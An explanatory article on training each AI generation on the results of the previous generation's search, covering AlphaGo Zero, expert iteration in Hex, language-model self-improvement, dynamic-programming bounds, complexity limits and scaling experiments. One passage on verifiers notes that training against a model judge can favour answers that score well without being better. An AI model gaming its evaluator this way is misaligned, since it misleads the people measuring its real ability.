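# How far AI can improve by training each generation on the results of the last one's search

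## Training search into a policy, and repeating it

An AI system that plays a game or answers a question usually does better if it tries several possibilities before it commits to one. This search takes computation, and the system has to search again for every new problem. Developers can move part of that computation into training by letting the current system search, recording the answers it reaches, and training the next system to give those answers immediately. The next system can then search from a better starting point, so developers can repeat the process. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero went from random moves to superhuman play this way in 2017, and in some forecasts of rapid AI progress, such as the AI 2027 scenario, language models make similar gains.

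A *policy* is the part of a model that proposes a move or an answer directly, without trying out alternatives. *Search* is extra computation on one problem before answering, such as exploring a tree of moves, sampling many answers, or reasoning at length. *Amplification* makes a model stronger on a problem by giving it search. *Distillation* trains a model to reproduce another system's outputs with less computation. When that system is a search, researchers also call this amortizing or compiling the search. A *generation* is one amplification followed by one distillation. Writers on language models mostly call the repeated cycle iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). The version that alternates tree search with imitation of its results has an older name, expert iteration.

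### Policy, value, tree search and rating

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero's single neural network. The network takes a board position and returns a policy and a value estimate. The policy gives a probability for each of the 361 points on the board and for passing. The value estimate is a number between −1 and 1 that forecasts whether the player to move will win. The network can play a whole game by itself if it always takes its most probable move.

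A tree search looks ahead by following sequences of moves and replies and judging the positions where they end. Go has too many sequences to follow them all, so AlphaGo Zero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which grows its tree one sequence at a time and mostly explores those that have gone well so far. The policy narrows the moves the search tries, and the value estimate lets it judge a position without playing the game out to the end.

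Researchers compare such programs on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, A's expected score per game (a win counts 1, a draw ½) is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Equal ratings give 50%, a lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 200 gives 76%. Only differences carry meaning, and only among players in the same pool, so a Go program at 3,000 and a chess program at 3,000 have nothing in common. The formula holds up reasonably well on AlphaGo Zero itself. Its final rating stood 327 points above that of AlphaGo Master, an earlier program that used human game data, which implies a score of 87%. In a 100-game match with much longer thinking times AlphaGo Zero won 89. (The paper prints the formula with a natural exponential in place of the power of ten. That version would predict only 69%, and it does not fit the paper's own remark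 that 200 points mean a 75% chance of winning.)

### One generation of AlphaGo Zero

The program starts with random network weights and plays games against itself. Before every move it runs 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds. A simulation starts at the current position and walks down the tree. For each move *a* in a position *s*, the tree stores the number of visits so far, N(s,a), the average value of the positions that lay beyond that move, Q(s,a), and the probability that the network gave the move, P(s,a). At each step the simulation takes the move with the highest

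Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(total visits to s) / (1 + N(s,a))

where c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves that the network rates highly and the search has seldom tried, and it fades as visits accumulate. When the simulation arrives at a position outside the tree, the network evaluates that position once, and the program passes the value back up the path and updates every average along it. If the line has reached the end of the game, the rules supply the score.

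The visit counts become the policy target. Suppose the network gave a move a probability of 10%, but the search found that it led to good positions and spent 960 of its 1,600 simulations there. The move received 60% of the visits, so training will push the network's probability from 10% towards 60%. Silver and colleagues note that moves chosen using the search probabilities are usually much stronger than those chosen using the raw network's, and the method depends on this. To keep the games varied, the program chooses each of its first 30 moves at random, with probabilities proportional to the visit counts, and adds random noise to the network's probabilities at the root of the tree.

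The game result becomes the value target. When the game ends, the program labels every position in it with z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here v is the network's value estimate, p its move probabilities and π the search's visit shares. The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the winner, the second penalises disagreement with the search, and the third keeps the weights small to prevent overfitting. Each training step uses 2,048 positions from the latest 500,000 games.

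Every 1,000 training steps, a new candidate network plays 400 games against the current best and replaces it only if it wins more than 55% of them. The best network then guides the search in the next 25,000 games of self-play. Both networks use the full search in the 400 games, so they are selected for how well they guide a search, not for how well they play without one. The only outside information in the loop is the rules of Go, which determine the legal moves and the winner of each game.

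### Expert iteration, in games and in language models

At about the same time, and independently, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, published the same idea as a general algorithm. They call the search the expert and the network the apprentice. In outline:

```
policy = initial policy
expert = tree search that uses policy
for k = 1, 2, 3, ...
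    positions = sample from games that policy plays against itself
    targets   = the expert's choice in each position
    policy    = train a network to predict targets from positions
    expert    = tree search that uses the new policy
```

The last line turns imitation into a cycle. Without it the apprentice could at best catch up with a fixed teacher.

Anthony and colleagues tested the algorithm on Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board, using a 9×9 board. They first trained a network to imitate a plain tree search of 10,000 simulations per move. After four batches of 100,000 positions, the network without any search won 87 of 162 games against the search it had copied. When the network guided the same search, the combination beat the plain search in 97% of games. This was a far larger gain than doubling the plain search's simulations, which won only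 56% of games against the original. Later in training, the apprentice networks alone comfortably beat the experts of earlier generations.

How much the network learns from a search also depends on what developers record. One Hex network learned only which move the search chose, while another learned the full distribution of the search's visits across moves. The two predicted the search's top move about equally well, but the second played about 50 Elo points better because the visit distribution showed which mistakes would be serious.

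For a language model, the counterpart of the tree is usually a set of attempts. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a *verifier* keeps the good ones, and the developers retrain the model on those. The verifier is whatever decides that an answer is good, such as game rules, a proof checker, software tests, a reference answer or another model. *ProofOptimizer* (2025), for example, trained a model to shorten formal mathematical proofs, starting with 145,000 proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

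| Step | AlphaGo Zero | *ProofOptimizer* |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 1,600 simulations for each move | Four attempts to shorten each proof |
| Check | The rules decide who won | Lean rejects broken proofs; the shortest valid one wins |
| Retrain | Fit the visit shares and the game results | Fine-tune on proofs that became at least 20% shorter |
| Repeat | The new network guides the next search | The new model works on the shortened proofs |

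The analogy with AlphaGo Zero is loose because developers of language models often train on the reasoning text as well as the answer. AlphaGo Zero's training targets are moves, so its network learns to produce the conclusion of a search without searching. A language model trained on reasoning text learns to write better reasoning, but it still has to write it out, using computation for the search each time. Both methods can improve the model, but only training on the answer alone removes the need for the search.

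*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) comes closer to the original tree-search method. Its model, QUEEN, proposes candidate moves in a chess position, analyses the positions that follow, and merges the analyses into one explanation of the starting position. The researchers train QUEEN to write the merged explanation directly, then repeat the process. Over seven rounds, each with about 400,000 starting positions, QUEEN's rating rose from 1782 to 2697, or about 130 points a round. But QUEEN reads the board through a frozen chess network that already plays at a near-superhuman level without search, and the much stronger engine Stockfish checks its candidate moves. Part of the gain may come from the language model learning to put into words what the chess network already encodes.

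In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on text made from the records of game-playing search programs. This raised the model's win rate on games outside the training set from 15% to 45%. The process was a single distillation rather than a cycle, because the search programs stayed fixed throughout and never used the language model.

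### Where AlphaGo Zero ended

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice. The first run lasted three days and 4.9 million games, after which the program beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0. The second run used a network twice as deep and lasted about 40 days and 29 million games, or about 1,160 batches of 25,000. Silver and colleagues then entered the program from the second run in a tournament at five seconds per move, where it reached 5,185 Elo. The same network without search reached 3,055. AlphaGo Fan, which used search and had beaten the European champion in 2015, reached 3,144.

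Taken literally, the Elo formula converts the difference of 2,130 points into about one win in 210,000 games for the bare network against the same network with search. A gap that large can only be estimated by chaining together results against programs of intermediate strength. It also reflects a larger search than the one used in training. The program had five seconds per move in the tournament and about 0.4 in self-play, so the gap with the training search was presumably smaller, but the paper does not report it.

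In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord interprets these two ratings as showing a performance plateau at the end of the 40 days, when the network "could no longer meaningfully improve its predictions" of what its own search would choose. That may be right, but Silver and colleagues report no plateau and no test of whether the network's agreement with the search had stopped improving. The ratings also fit other explanations. The run may have ended while the program was still improving slowly. The training schedule may also have contributed, because it cut the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) to a hundredth of its starting value after 600,000 steps. The long run had 3.1 million steps, so about four fifths of it used the lowest rate.

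In a podcast interview that Chess.com reported in *Creator David Silver On AlphaZero's (Infinite?) Strength*, David Silver, the paper's lead author, predicted that AlphaZero, the successor that also learned chess and shogi, would beat its existing self 100–0 if someone ran it with much more computing power. He expected the same to happen again a few years later. His prediction is consistent with Ord, because a network of one size can stop learning from its search while a larger network trained on more games continues to improve. Other groups also got the loop to work at scale. *ELF OpenGo* (2019), an open reimplementation, won all 20 of its games against top professionals, and *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) introduced KataGo, one of the public programs that continued the method.

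### Accounting for the gain

Anthony and colleagues name two quantities that control how fast expert iteration learns. One is the distance between the apprentice and the expert that searches with its help, which caps what the next apprentice can gain by imitation. The other is how close the next apprentice comes to that cap. The first is the *search gap*, how much better a model performs with a stated amount of search than without it. The second is the *absorbed share*, the fraction of that gap that the next generation keeps when it plays or answers without search. Together they give

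strength(k+1) = strength(k) + absorbed share × search gap

where strength(k) is the rating of generation k without search. This is bookkeeping and predicts nothing by itself, since both quantities can change from one generation to the next. The share can even exceed one. In the Hex experiment the first network slightly outplayed the search it had copied, so it absorbed the whole gap and a little more. Its 97% score once it had a search of its own corresponds to a lead of about 600 Elo points over the plain search, so a new gap of nearly that size opened at once.

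If the search gap is 300 points and the absorbed share is 0.5, the next generation gains 150 points. If each gain after that is 20% smaller than the last, the gains run 150, 120, 96, 77 and so on, and add up to 150 / (1 − 0.8) = 750 points. About 670 of those points come from the first ten generations.

If the teacher (the policy plus search) never improves, the gap halves each generation. The gains are then 150, 75, 37.5 and so on, and the policy levels off at 300, the level of the original search. The other 450 points in the first case come only from the teacher's own improvement. After one generation in that case, the policy has risen by 150 and the gap has shrunk from 300 to 240, so the teacher must have risen by 90. How much a better policy improves the search therefore matters more to the final level than the size of the first gain.

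The total also depends heavily on how fast the gains shrink. If each gain is 10% smaller than the last instead of 20%, the total doubles to 1,500 points. Some shrinking sequences have no ceiling. Gains of 150, then a half of 150, then a third, then a quarter, and so on, add up to only 440 points after ten generations, but the total passes 750 at the 83rd and keeps growing, though ever more slowly. Falling gains over a few early generations are therefore poor evidence of where the process will end.

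### Three ways for the cycle to stop

The formula gives a zero gain if either factor is zero, and it misleads if the measurement of strength goes wrong.

The search may find nothing better than what the policy already proposes, either because play is already perfect or because the search is too small. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes runs of AlphaZero on a 9×9 Go board with different numbers of simulations per move. With two simulations, the program's score on the paper's percentage measure rose from 8% to 18% and then stayed between 17% and 19% as training continued. With 16, it reached 89%. If the runs used the same network, as the comparison suggests, the network could have learned to play much better, but the two-simulation search was too small to improve it further. Larger searches also require more computation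 per game. The runs with 64 simulations had reached only 72% by the end of the same training budget, though they were still improving.

Improvement can also stop because the network cannot learn the better answers that the search still finds. The gap between the two stays wide, but the share of it that training closes falls towards zero. Ord thinks AlphaGo Zero stopped improving for this reason. The network may be too small, there may be too little training data, or the task may need more steps of computation than one pass through the network can perform. A larger network or more examples might help, while a deeper search, which might help if the search were weak, would mostly widen the gap.

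The third possibility is that the verifier can no longer distinguish better from worse. In Go the rules determine the winner correctly however strong the players become, but small improvements are still hard to detect. A score of 55% corresponds to a lead of 35 Elo points, and chance alone moves a 400-game result by about 2.5 percentage points either way. Detecting a gain of 5 Elo points with similar confidence would take nearly 20,000 games. With language models, the verifier may also measure the wrong thing. Lean guarantees that a shortened proof is valid, but *ProofOptimizer* treats the shortest valid proof as the best, and it may not be the clearest. Where another model acts as judge, training can favour answers that score well without being better. The measured gap then looks large and the next generation learns to close it, but real ability stays the same or declines. Only a test that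 is independent of the verifier would reveal this.

Search helps almost any imperfect player, so a large remaining search gap does not show that more improvement is available. Someone who can multiply two six-digit numbers on paper but not in their head has a large gap of this sort, and years of practice may close little of it. AlphaGo Zero's 2,130-point gap could have occurred whether the network would have kept improving for another 40 days or had nothing left to learn at its size. Finding out which was true would require training the next generation and measuring it without search. A small gap is no more reliable as a guide, since the two-simulation program on the 9×9 board stopped improving while still far short of what the same algorithm reached with a larger search.

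## What theory says about where the process must stop

Under ideal conditions, repeated amplification and distillation ends in perfect play. The proof comes from dynamic programming, the mathematics of sequential decisions, and is several decades older than AlphaGo Zero. No real program meets these conditions, and most of the relevant theory concerns what happens when the conditions don't hold.

### The policy improvement theorem

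An agent moves between states and collects rewards. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count less. V^π(s) is the expected total discounted reward when the agent starts in state s and follows policy π. Q^π(s,a) is the expected total when the agent starts in s, takes action a first, and follows π from then on.

Suppose a second policy π′ chooses, in every state, an action that is at least as good as following π:

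Q^π(s, π′(s)) ≥ V^π(s) for every s

If following π′ for one step and π afterwards is no worse than following π throughout, whatever the starting state, then V^π′(s) ≥ V^π(s) for every s. Following π′ for two steps before returning to π is no worse than following it for one, because the same assumption holds in whatever state the agent has reached after the first step. Repeating this argument adds one step of π′ at a time, and in the limit the agent follows π′ alone.

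A search one move deep is enough to find a better policy if one exists. The agent computes Q^π(s,a) for every action and takes the action with the highest value. If this doesn't change its choice in any state, V^π(s) already equals the highest Q^π(s,a) in every state, and only an optimal policy has that property. The cycle, called policy iteration in its exact form, therefore cannot stop before it reaches an optimal policy. It also ends, because a finite problem has finitely many policies and each new one improves on the last.

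A more direct argument applies to two-player games of limited length. After one generation of one-move lookahead, the program plays perfectly in every position that is one move from the end, because it can see the results. Those positions now have correct values, so the next generation also plays perfectly two moves from the end, and each later generation extends this one move further back. If no game can exceed 400 moves, 400 generations are enough for perfect play, and a deeper search needs fewer.

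The argument requires exact values, because a lookahead using a wrong value may prefer a worse move. The program must also search every position, including those that good players never reach, because a common move may be sound only because of a rare reply. Finally, it needs enough memory to store a separate answer for each position, so that correcting one answer never makes another worse. AlphaGo Zero had only estimated values and one set of shared weights. Its long training run covered a few billion positions, while 19×19 Go has about 10^170 legal ones.

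### How far small errors can carry

Suppose the lookahead is exact but the value estimates can be wrong by up to ε in any state. Let gap(k) be the largest amount, over all states, by which generation k falls short of optimal play. Then

gap(k+1) ≤ γ · gap(k) + 2γε/(1−γ)

Without errors, each generation shrinks the gap at least by the factor γ. The second term is the ground that a generation can lose. If the estimate for one state is ε too high and the estimate for another is ε too low, the agent can make a choice that costs it 2γε, and it may repeat that choice at every later step. The gap can stop shrinking once the two terms balance, which happens at

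2γε/(1−γ)²

If γ = 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible total is 100. With ε = 0.001, every estimate is accurate to one part in 100,000 of that range. The policy can still lose up to 0.198 in each generation, and however many generations are run, it is guaranteed only to come within 19.8 of the best possible return, a gap of about a fifth of the maximum. With γ = 0.999 and the same ε, the formula gives 1,998, which exceeds the highest possible total of 1,000, so it guarantees nothing.

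The formula cannot be tightened, because there is a problem that attains it. *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2012) gives the example, a chain of numbered states in which staying put carries a penalty and moving down the chain does not, so the best policy always moves down. The cycle starts from the correct values, but errors no larger than ε cause each generation's policy to stay put in exactly one state. That state is different in each generation, and the policy's loss there grows towards the limit.

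The bounds are much better in milder cases. *Performance Bounds for Lambda Policy Iteration* (2007) shows that one factor of 1/(1−γ) disappears when the cycles settle on a single policy, which lowers the limit in the example from 19.8 to about 0.2. *Performance Bounds for Policy-Based Average Reward Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) derives bounds for long-run average reward that stay finite as γ approaches 1, but it assumes that every policy keeps visiting every state, which is the coverage condition again.

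Deeper search also helps. If the agent plans ten moves exactly and carries them all out before consulting its estimates again, γ¹⁰ replaces γ in the formula and the limit is again about 0.2. But exact lookahead takes a lot of computation. With 30 legal moves per position, there are about 590 trillion possible ten-move lines.

The bound assumes that errors fall in the most damaging places, so a program may do better than the bound guarantees. But the guarantee is weak, because ε is the largest error in any state, and a neural network that is accurate on average can be badly wrong in some states. For a program like AlphaGo Zero, the theory therefore neither guarantees perfect play nor predicts where improvement will end.

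### What can be compiled

Because the theorem requires unlimited memory, it matters how compactly the results of a search can be stored. Computer scientists have studied this question under the name *knowledge compilation*. They divide a reasoning problem into a part known in advance, such as a set of rules, and a part that arrives later, such as a question about the rules. The compiler can spend any amount of time on the rules, but its output may grow only polynomially with their size (like n² or n³, not 2ⁿ). A program must then be able to answer each question from that output in polynomial time.

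Training a policy fits this description, and the weights are the compiled output. Because the compiler has unlimited time, a negative result applies to every training method and any number of generations.

*Space Efficiency of Propositional Knowledge Representation Formalisms* (Cadoli, Donini and colleagues, 2011) gives such a result for propositional logic, where the task is to decide whether a formula follows from a set of statements built with "and", "or" and "not". The task remains as hard as any in its class even after arbitrary preprocessing of the statements, so a compact and fast compilation very probably does not exist. Some other problems can be compiled, including certain forms of belief revision, which updates a set of beliefs when a new fact contradicts it. *Compiling Existential-Positive Queries to Bounded-Variable Fragments* (2026) rules out compact compilation into any format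 for several classes of database queries.

These results rest on a theorem that Richard Karp and Richard Lipton published in 1980. It concerns programs that receive an extra string, called advice, along with their input. The advice may be hard or even impossible to compute, but it must be of polynomial length and the same for all inputs of a given size. A network's weights are advice of this kind. If fast programs with advice could solve every problem in NP (the problems whose solutions are quick to check), the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. The hierarchy is a series of problem classes in which each level adds another alternation of the form "there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a move…". Cadoli and colleagues note that most specialists consider a collapse very unlikely.

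Chess and Go are harder still when the board can be any size. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that deciding who wins a chess position on an n×n board is EXPTIME-complete, as hard as any problem a computer can solve in exponential time. John Robson proved the same for Go in 1983, under rules that forbid only the immediate recapture of a single stone. No polynomial-time program can solve such problems, a result that doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture, so no single fast policy can play perfectly on all board sizes. Training a separate network for each size would not avoid the difficulty, because the networks would again amount to advice, and their existence would again collapse the hierarchy.

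### Tablebases, or search stored in full

Anything can be compiled into a lookup table if the table is allowed to be exponentially large. Chess endgame tablebases, for example, record the result of perfect play for every position with a given number of pieces. The program that generates them starts from checkmates and works backwards, marking the positions where a player can checkmate in one move, then those where the opponent cannot avoid such a position, and so on. This carries out the backward argument for Go-like games in full, storing an exact value for every position, however much disk space that takes.

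| Pieces on the board | Legal positions | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.8 trillion | 160 GB |
| 7 | 420 trillion | 18.4 TB |
| 8, partial set | 500 trillion | 63 TiB |
| 8, complete | 38,000 trillion | 1–2 PB (estimate) |

A chess game starts with 32 pieces, but even the complete eight-piece set is "not on the horizon", according to *Op1*, the announcement of the partial set on the free chess site Lichess. The estimate of the complete set's size comes from a post in the forum thread *Tablebase suggestion*.

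The six- and seven-piece tables both take up about a third of a bit per position. Ordinary compression shrinks the tables considerably, but it does not become more effective as the number of positions grows, so storage increases about a hundredfold with each added piece. To do better, a neural network has to find regularities that hold across many positions. How much regularity chess contains is an empirical question. *Tablebase revelations* (2026) highlights one position in the new set that takes 584 moves to win, and there may be no short general rule for playing it.

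Tablebases also show why coverage matters. To solve the endings in which a rook and three pawns face a rook and one pawn, the program must first solve 175 other endings that pawn promotions can lead to. If it considered only promotions to a queen, it would need to solve only 8. Positions that force a player to promote to a lesser piece are rare, but leaving them out would also give wrong results for some ordinary positions.

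### One pass or many written steps

Language models can answer at once or write out their reasoning first. Nearly all are transformers, networks that process the whole input through a fixed number of layers for each token (a word or part of a word) they produce. A longer input gives each layer more work to do in parallel but does not add layers. A calculation in which each step depends on the previous result is therefore difficult to finish in one pass.

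One pass through a transformer can solve only problems in the complexity class TC⁰, which are those solvable by circuits of constant depth and polynomial size with "and", "or", "not" and majority gates. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed how this limit changes when the model writes intermediate tokens and reads them back. Some of the limits they found depend on standard conjectures, and some of the abilities require a small change to the usual architecture.

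| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, which leaves out simulating some simple state machines |
| About log n | Slightly more at best; it still cannot decide whether a directed graph connects two points |
| About n | Simulate any finite-state machine |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

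Distilling a long search into shorter reasoning is thus very different from distilling it into an immediate answer. A model that learns to skip dead ends may cut its reasoning to a tenth and still have enough steps for the problem, but it loses those steps if it has to answer in one pass. Even polynomially long reasoning is not enough for perfect play on boards of every size, because that takes exponential time.

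*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) defines the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any circuit of constant depth and polynomial size can reach on it. A transformer that answers after a fixed number of passes cannot exceed this ceiling, no matter how it is trained. The paper's main test uses a set of 60 rotations. The model reads a random sequence of them and has to name the single rotation equivalent to the whole sequence. Guessing succeeds one time in 60, or 1.7%, which is also the theoretical ceiling for long sequences.

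Small transformers that wrote down the running result after each rotation were right every time, for sequences of up to 128 rotations. Replacing these notes with filler reduced accuracy to between 1.5% and 1.9%. Other models were trained to work without notes, with the correct running result as a training signal at every position. They kept track for about 8 rotations with two layers, about 30 with four, and about 110 with eight.

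Two of the results reflect the limits of training more than the limits set by theory. On another set of 60 elements, for which a shallow circuit can compute the answer exactly, four-layer models without notes reached only 25% on sequences of 128, because training did not find the circuit. He and colleagues also trained models to write only every k-th running result, and all of these models failed. Theory does not require them to fail when k is small, because combining two rotations takes only a fixed table with 3,600 entries, which a network can store. A search can therefore be compact enough to fit in the policy, but the training procedure may still fail to find it. The absorbed share then falls well before any theoretical ceiling applies.

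### Does the worst case matter?

These theorems concern the hardest inputs and inputs of unlimited size, but chess is played on an 8×8 board. A finite table could in principle answer every chess position, so the EXPTIME result puts no limit on ordinary chess. The same applies to ladders in Go, which are forced sequences of captures that can run across the whole board. A network of fixed depth cannot follow ladders of every length, but a 19×19 board limits their length, so a network with enough layers can follow them all.

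Typical problems can also be far easier than the worst ones. Satisfiability, the question of whether a formula's variables can be set to true or false so that the formula is true, is among the hardest problems in NP, yet programs regularly solve industrial examples with millions of variables. And a policy only needs to be good in the situations where it will be used. The partial eight-piece chess tablebase covers 1.3% of legal eight-piece positions but about half of the eight-piece endings that players reach.

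The reply shows that the chess and Go theorems do not limit actual programs, but it is less convincing for single-pass answers. He and his colleagues distinguish tasks where constant-depth circuits fail only on some inputs from tasks where they fail on a fixed share of typical inputs. The rotation task is of the second kind, and the four-layer models lost track after only 30 rotations. However, each doubling of the layers nearly quadrupled the number of rotations the models could follow. Three measurements cannot establish that this trend would continue, but if it did, a 64-layer model could follow several thousand rotations in one pass.

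Nobody knows the highest accuracy a model could reach on ordinary mathematics problems without written reasoning. When He and colleagues replaced the written reasoning of four open models with filler, accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark dropped by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13% and 33%. The largest model kept the most accuracy. But the developers had trained these models to reason in writing, so the drop shows how much they rely on it. A model trained to answer directly might do better, though the theory gives no figure for how much.

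### Learning from one's own samples

The searches described so far had a reliable way to judge results, such as the rules of a game. A language model that grades its own answers has no outside source of information, and by a basic result of information theory, processing its output cannot add information that the model lacked. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that the gain from training on such answers is computational. A model may be able to recognise a good answer that it seldom produces, and training can make it produce that answer more often, which they call *sharpening*.

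In the main analysis, the model scores an answer by the probability it gives the whole text, so the best answer y\*(x) to a prompt x is the most likely one. A model can easily fail to produce it, because choosing the most likely token at each step does not always lead to the most likely text. Sharpening succeeds if the new model gives y\*(x) a probability of at least 1 − δ on all but a fraction ε of prompts. Once that probability exceeds one half, choosing the most likely token at each step is certain to produce y\*(x).

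The cost depends on *coverage*, meaning how often the original model already produces the best answer. Huang and colleagues measure it with the coefficient

C = average over prompts of 1 / π_base(y\*(x) | x)

where π_base is the original model. If the best answer has a probability of 1% on every prompt, C is 100. If it has 50% on half the prompts and 0.01% on the rest, C is 5,001, so the difficult prompts dominate. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method which only draws samples and reads their probabilities needs a number of samples roughly proportional to C. The simplest method, which draws many answers per prompt and trains on the best, comes close to this minimum.

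Methods that deliberately explore unusual answers can need less data, but *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) proves that coverage still sets a minimum on the running time of any algorithm in a broad class.

The single-pass limits apply less directly to training on the best of many sampled answers. Huang and colleagues point out that the answers are sampled independently, so this training compresses parallel computation. The model can still write out its reasoning at full length and produce the good version more often. The simulations in a Monte Carlo tree search are not independent, because each one uses statistics from earlier ones.

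Sharpening in this form also ends once the model gives nearly all its probability to the answer it already rated highest, because drawing more samples then turns up nothing it rates higher. If that answer is wrong, the model will now give it almost every time.

### The gap between generating and verifying

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, allow any scoring method and measure what it contributes. Let J(f) be the accuracy of a model f. Let a verifier g, which can be the same model, score the answers, and keep only those that score well. The *generation–verification gap* is

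gap(f, g) = J(f after filtering by g) − J(f)

This is a search gap in which the search is sampling and filtering. It is positive only if the answers vary in quality and the verifier can tell better ones from worse ones. The next generation then gains at least the gap minus the accuracy lost in distillation. Because a model that is right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point, Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each prompt by the room left for improvement.

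Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, but the gap is sometimes zero. On trivia questions, Alibaba's Qwen-2 models showed gaps below one percentage point, although the largest answered 41% correctly. A model that does not know a fact cannot check it. On 4×4 sudoku, which is easy to check in principle, the three smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing, while filtering raised the largest model's accuracy from 9% to 26%. An easily checked task is therefore not enough if the model is too weak to check it. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found a similar threshold on logic puzzles, where a model with 1 billion parameters improved only from 7.8% to 8.4%, while one with 4 billion gained 31% relative to its starting accuracy.

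Song and colleagues also varied the generator and the verifier separately. With the verifier fixed, the gap shrank as the generator became stronger, because a better model's mistakes are harder to spot. Each round should therefore yield less than the last unless verification improves too. In their repeated runs, the gap closed after two or three rounds.

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, put this into equations. In their model the solver (the language model answering directly) and the verifier (the same model choosing among its answers) both improve at rates that depend on the gap between them. If the verifier improves r times as fast as the solver, and improvement continues until the gap is gone, then

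total gain = initial gap / (1 − r)

In the earlier Elo example, r was 90/150, or 0.6, and the formula gives the same total of 300/0.4 = 750 points. With r = 0.9, the total would be 3,000. Ability approaches the limit exponentially, and Sun and colleagues found that such curves fit several models well. But they assume that r is below 1, which guarantees a ceiling. They also measure ability by the model's uncertainty about its answers, which can fall while the answers stay wrong.

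Other theory explains why an unsupervised model can improve. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) show that methods such as debate between copies of a model favour sets of answers that are predictable from one another. If true answers fit together better than false ones, consistency can substitute for an outside check. But a consistent set of errors would pass the same test. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in which training on a model's own majority votes helped at first and later made performance collapse.

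An outside verifier, such as a proof checker, removes the information limit but not the coverage problem. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, it needs about a million attempts to find one solution to learn from. If training on easier problems raises its success rate on the hard one to one in 10,000, the next generation needs only about 10,000 attempts. The sharpening bounds take the original model as given, so they limit what one generation can extract from it with a given amount of compute. They don't establish how much success on easier problems raises the chance of solving harder ones, and with a reliable verifier, that largely determines how long the cycle can continue.

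## Experiments in small games where perfect play is known

When a self-play program stops improving at Go, nobody knows how much better it could have become. In a solved game, a solver can work out the result of any position under perfect play. If a program levels off below perfect play, the cause is the network or the training, because better play is possible. Connect Four has about 4.5 trillion positions, and *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (2025) presents a complete look-up solution. In Hex, the program MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Training on these games also takes little enough computing that researchers can train hundreds of networks instead of one or two.

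### Hex from 3×3 to 9×9

The founding study, *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021), trained about 200 AlphaZero networks on the seven board sizes from 3×3 to 9×9. The smallest network had one layer of one neuron, and the largest had eight layers of 1,024. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training, played them against each other about 700 million times, and fixed the Elo scale so that perfect play had a rating of zero. The players searched 64 nodes (positions in the tree) per move in both training and the main matches.

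Each network's rating follows an S-shaped curve as training compute grows, starting at random play and levelling off at a height that differs between networks. When a network levels off below zero, the limit does not come from Hex itself, because other networks trained by the same method reach higher ratings. The best networks matched MoHex.

Jones then took the best rating that any network had reached for each amount of compute. Between random play and perfect play, this frontier fits

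rating = 510 · log₁₀(compute) − 430 · (board size) − 4,400

The best rating rises by about 500 Elo for every tenfold increase in training compute. Perfect play has a rating of zero, so setting the rating to zero in the formula gives the compute needed to reach it. Each extra row and column adds 430/510, or 0.84, to the base-10 logarithm of that compute, which multiplies the compute by about 7. For the 9×9 board, the formula gives about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations. A single consumer graphics card came within 50 Elo points of perfect play on that board in just under three hours.

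These 500 points come from larger networks overtaking smaller ones at the frontier, not from running the cycle for longer on one network. A single network gains less and less as it approaches its plateau. This pattern agrees with David Silver's prediction about AlphaZero.

Performance rose smoothly, and curves fitted to the smaller boards predicted the results on the larger ones. Jones had wondered whether performance would jump at some point, as it might if a network suddenly learned a key idea. By the fitted slope, a player with twice its opponent's training compute wins about 70% of the time. Jones compares this with a contest in which each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. In that contest, a player with twice as many draws as its opponent wins two-thirds of the time. Jones regards the resemblance as a coincidence until other games show it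 too.

### The price of doing without search

On the 9×9 board, Jones also varied the search during play from 1 node to 512. A player trained with ten times more compute needed only about a fifteenth of the search compute to play equally well. This ratio held down to a single node, where the network plays with almost no help from search.

Suppose a player uses 512 nodes per move and its developers want the same strength without search. Training with 100 times more compute cuts the search by a factor of 15 × 15 = 225, to about 2.3 nodes. Doubling the training compute again removes the rest, for a total increase of about 200 times. This assumes that every node takes the same amount of compute, although a larger network needs more for each one.

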